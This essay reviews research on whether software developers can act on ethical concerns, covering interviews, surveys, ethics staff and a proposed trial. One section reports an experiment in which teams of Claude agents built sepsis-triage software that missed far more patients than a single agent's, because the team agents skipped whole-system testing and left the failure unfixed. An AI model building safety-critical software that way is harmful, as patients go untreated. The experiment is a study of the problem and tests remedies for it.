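In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on or were supposed to work on. They left "ethical" undefined so that their own categories would not limit the answers. Between May and August 2022 they received 115 survey responses, mostly from North America and Europe, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

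Engineers found it easier to get a bug fixed than to change what their company wanted. One interviewee reported a possible error in safety software for construction cranes. There had been several serious crane accidents, so the company investigated thoroughly and found a data entry mistake. Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and objected to the business itself. He saw no point in saying so, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

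Many concerns fell between these extremes. One engineer's boss wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested tracking people only at the work site. His manager agreed that the company couldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the solution as too much work. Another engineer had to write software that rounded the GPS coordinates of houses, which could have wrongly denied people flood insurance. He proposed marking houses near the boundary for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

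Both engineers had done what the EDAP scheme requires of a team: they had recognised a problem, weighed it and found a technical solution. But they lacked the authority to spend working hours on it. A one-hour ethics meeting in each two-week sprint takes up only about 1.25 percent of developers' working time. Fixing the problems they find can take far longer, so a company that allows time only for the meeting gives them little help in acting on their concerns.

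Some objections did change products. A researcher who feared that face recognition would be used for surveillance persuaded his managers to build software that checks whether two pictures show the same person, instead of software that identifies strangers. He told them that the team was too understaffed for the more ambitious version. Anyone reading the project's records later might find only the staffing problem, not his moral reason. In another case, an engineer thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, so he refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update.

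Some people are less able to take that risk than others. Respondents with savings or without dependants found it easier to refuse work, while immigrants on some US work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and don't quickly find another. Several people reported anxiety or depression after raising a concern. A friendly workplace didn't always help, since some respondents found it harder to confront a boss they liked. One company had a policy that nobody had to work on military software. Such a rule seems better than relying on courage, because an employee can use it without winning an argument.

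Widder and colleagues' results show that acting on an ethical concern is often harder than recognising it. The study doesn't measure how common these experiences are, because it recruited volunteers who had concerns to report.

### Staff who promote ethics inside companies

A company might try to solve this by hiring people to work on ethics. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements.

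The ethics workers generally found product teams friendly but had little authority over them. They described three main obstacles:

- *Launch dates.* Product managers controlled time and money, and resisted recommendations that might delay a launch. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive.
- *Performance targets.* Companies rewarded growth and revenue, which are easy to count. An intern who wanted to slow down a platform's engagement had to prove that the company would otherwise lose more money, and never found evidence strong enough.
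- *Reorganisations.* Ethics workers relied on personal relationships, which they lost whenever the company rearranged its teams. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

The third obstacle, frequent reorganisation, is awkward for the Munich group because Ali and colleagues associate it with agile development. Scrum doesn't require reorganisations, however, and a company could adopt short sprints while keeping its teams together. The problem with targets may be easier to reduce. When ethics workers recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether to aim for 80 or 85 percent, and often nobody could tell them. Including a threshold in the definition of done would give engineers a target, although somebody would still have to justify the number.

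The ethics workers had no formal authority, so they used persuasion. One rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This approach makes sense when the ethical choice also improves the product, as with the crane software, but it would not have helped the payday lender's employee. Another ethics worker left his company because he expected to be the one who had to warn others about problems just before a launch, with no protection if he did.

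In a 2013 study, the information scientist Katie Shilton gave a more hopeful account of persuasion. She spent time with a university laboratory that was designing phone software to collect data about people's movements and habits. She used the term "values levers" for ordinary design activities that start a conversation about values and help a team agree to treat them as design goals. One lever was self-testing. Developers who tracked their own movements saw how much the data revealed about them and began to take privacy more seriously. The call-centre team could do something similar by running the sentiment analysis on its own meetings for a week.

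A university laboratory probably faces less pressure from investors than a company does, so its members may have been freer to act on what they learned. Values levers can help a team notice a problem and agree about it, but they wouldn't have given the engineer with the tracking app the hours he needed.

### What newer surveys add

The newest surveys suggest developers have more influence than the interviews imply. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners in many countries through a paid online panel. About 57 percent reported at least some ethical issues in their employer's software. Of those who answered a further question, 38 percent said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

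Among the people who had reported ethical issues, 25 percent said they could rarely or never intervene, and 27 percent said that sharing their views with more senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the final product. Most respondents therefore believed they had some influence, though their answers were not checked against the products. Of the 22 people whose teams put deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with attention to ethics. But 57 percent of respondents said their teams prioritized quality, which included safety and accessibility.

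Women and Black respondents reported more influence than men and white respondents. People can have influence and still suffer for using it, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews by Ali and colleagues, in which people from marginalised groups described greater risks when they spoke up. The difference is also hard to interpret because the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from the Global South, so gender, race and region could each explain it.

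Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. About 81 percent thought the personal beliefs of their company's chief executive or founder influenced its products a great deal or a fair amount. If they are right, the chief executive or founder has partly set the range of norms and values a product can reflect before the team begins sprint 0.

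According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half of these developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 percent would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". That phrase is vague enough to include software that blocks abusive users, which many people would build with a clear conscience. The regret figure is more informative because it concerns something the developers had already done.

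### Does deliberation shift responsibility to employees?

Companies that ask developers to deliberate about ethics may also blame them for ethical failures. Suppose the engineer with the tracking app had worked in a team that used EDAP. After a scandal, the company could point to the team's meetings and say the developers were in charge of ethics, even though a manager had refused to pay for their solution.

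The Munich group replies that developers share responsibility with society and the company, which make the earlier decisions, and with operators and users, who are responsible for misuse. Gogoll and colleagues therefore want engineers to focus on what they can influence.

This is a fair account of who should be responsible for what, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else does their part. The engineers who worried about military uses were mostly objecting to decisions that the group assigns to companies and governments. If those decisions are wrong, careful deliberation about an algorithm won't correct them, and the engineer may have no better option than to leave. The group also thinks that developers who gain the freedom to decide are obliged to take ownership of the result, which seems right only for the decisions they are free to make.

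A company could show how responsibility is divided by recording who rejected a proposal and why. For the tracking app, the entry might read: "The team proposed tracking only on the work site. The head of product refused because of the cost." The head of product would then remain responsible for the decision. In Spiekermann and Winkler's version of value-based engineering, executives already sign the ranking of values, so having them sign refusals too would be a small change.

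Developers can also gain power by acting together, because a whole team that refuses to write a feature is much harder to replace than one engineer. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) documents 150 collective actions by technology workers. But more power for developers would not necessarily give the public what it wants. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reports that the values of AI developers differ significantly from those of the general population. A team that wins the right to stop a feature therefore has even more reason to consult the people who would use the product.

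### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of people and AI agents

Even people with enough power may not act if they think somebody else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 percent of those who believed nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening.

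Another difficulty in software development is that each person may see only one part of the product. The data engineer in Gogoll's insurance example may never see the resulting risk scores. The 40 developers interviewed for *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) had some authority to intervene but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because treating only the 27 patients needed to reach the safety target would have cost $1,445 per patient across the 100 test cases.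 The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. They repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. With the most capable one, Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two of the other models, the difference was 5 points or less. The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team:

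| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work | Did not close the gap |
| Every programmer is responsible for the safety of the whole system | Did not close the gap |
| Programmers must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
| All agents share a group chat | Helped somewhat with two models |
| The manager writes a safety document for everyone | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
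| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any file | Worked with three models, less evenly with the other two |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Worked most reliably |

The teams were less likely than the single agents to test the finished software as a whole, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across the models, the single agents' average advantage was 24 percentage points, which fell to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. Another AI model classified the behaviours. It had to support its answers with quotations, but it knew how each run had ended, which might have influenced it. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and the same behaviours explained them less well.

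The agents had no salary or visa to lose, so fear can't be the only reason teams overlook problems. A company that protected everyone who objected might still find that nobody had tested the whole product. In the sepsis task, making one agent responsible worked better than making all of them responsible, which bears on Haas and Sessler's worry that colleagues will leave ethics to a Value Lead. But this agent could change any part of the software, so it had much more power than an adviser, and human colleagues might become careless over months of relying on one person.

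Scrum makes the whole team accountable for each increment, which resembles the arrangement that failed in the experiment. A team could keep that rule and still give one developer a specific task. For the talking doll, that developer could run the traffic test before each release, with the authority to delay the release if the test showed when the family was away. The team could rotate the task so everyone learned to do it.

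### Does deliberation change the product?

There is little direct evidence that ethics tools change what teams build. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications on evaluations of 27 tools, such as checklists and software for measuring fairness. Most of the evaluations were small studies of whether people found a tool easy to use, but a team can find a tool easy to use and still build what it would have built without it. Few evaluations tested whether using a tool changed how people developed AI or what they produced.

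The evidence for ethical deliberation has much the same weakness. The diary-app evaluation relied mainly on what eight developers said about their own work, and the experiment on the ACM code measured choices in written scenarios. The engineers interviewed by Widder and colleagues sometimes changed products, but through persuasion and threats to resign, so their success is little evidence of whether a procedure like EDAP works. The sepsis experiment is better evidence about products because it measured the software, but its teams were AI agents and it tested ways of assigning responsibility. The Munich group announced its own study in 2020, but bidt's closing account describes a framework, several papers and a textbook, and does not mention a comparison of products.

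A randomised trial could fill this gap. Researchers might hire 80 professional teams to build the same appointment app for a clinic over four sprints. They would supply a ready-made calendar component without telling the teams that it sends patients' names to an outside company. Half the teams, chosen at random, would use the EDAP questions. The other half would spend the same time discussing quality in general, so that extra meeting time alone couldn't explain a difference.

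The researchers would also randomly give half the teams in each group a lead who could delay the release, and some paid hours for fixes:

| | No extra authority or hours | Lead with authority, and paid hours |
|---|---|---|
| General quality discussion | 20 teams | 20 teams |
| EDAP questions | 20 teams | 20 teams |

Testers who didn't know which group a team belonged to would then check whether each app still sent out patients' names, how much unnecessary data it collected, and whether a blind person could book an appointment with a screen reader. They would ignore the teams' opinions of the method and the quality of their written reasons, because a team can explain its decisions well and still build an app that leaks data.

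If 40 percent of teams fixed the leak without the EDAP questions and 70 percent fixed it with them, a comparison with 40 teams in each group would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With ten teams in each group, about four would likely fix the leak without the questions and seven with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Even 80 teams might be too few to show whether the questions help only when a team also has authority, which is probably what a company would most like to know.

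Such a trial would be expensive, and contractors hired for an experiment don't risk their careers by objecting. A large company that already planned to introduce EDAP could run a cheaper and more realistic one. It could randomly assign teams to start in January or July, and have outsiders compare what the two groups release before July. Some of the July teams would probably hear about the questions from colleagues and start early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The outsiders should also test the products again a year later, since the protections that teams add may not last.
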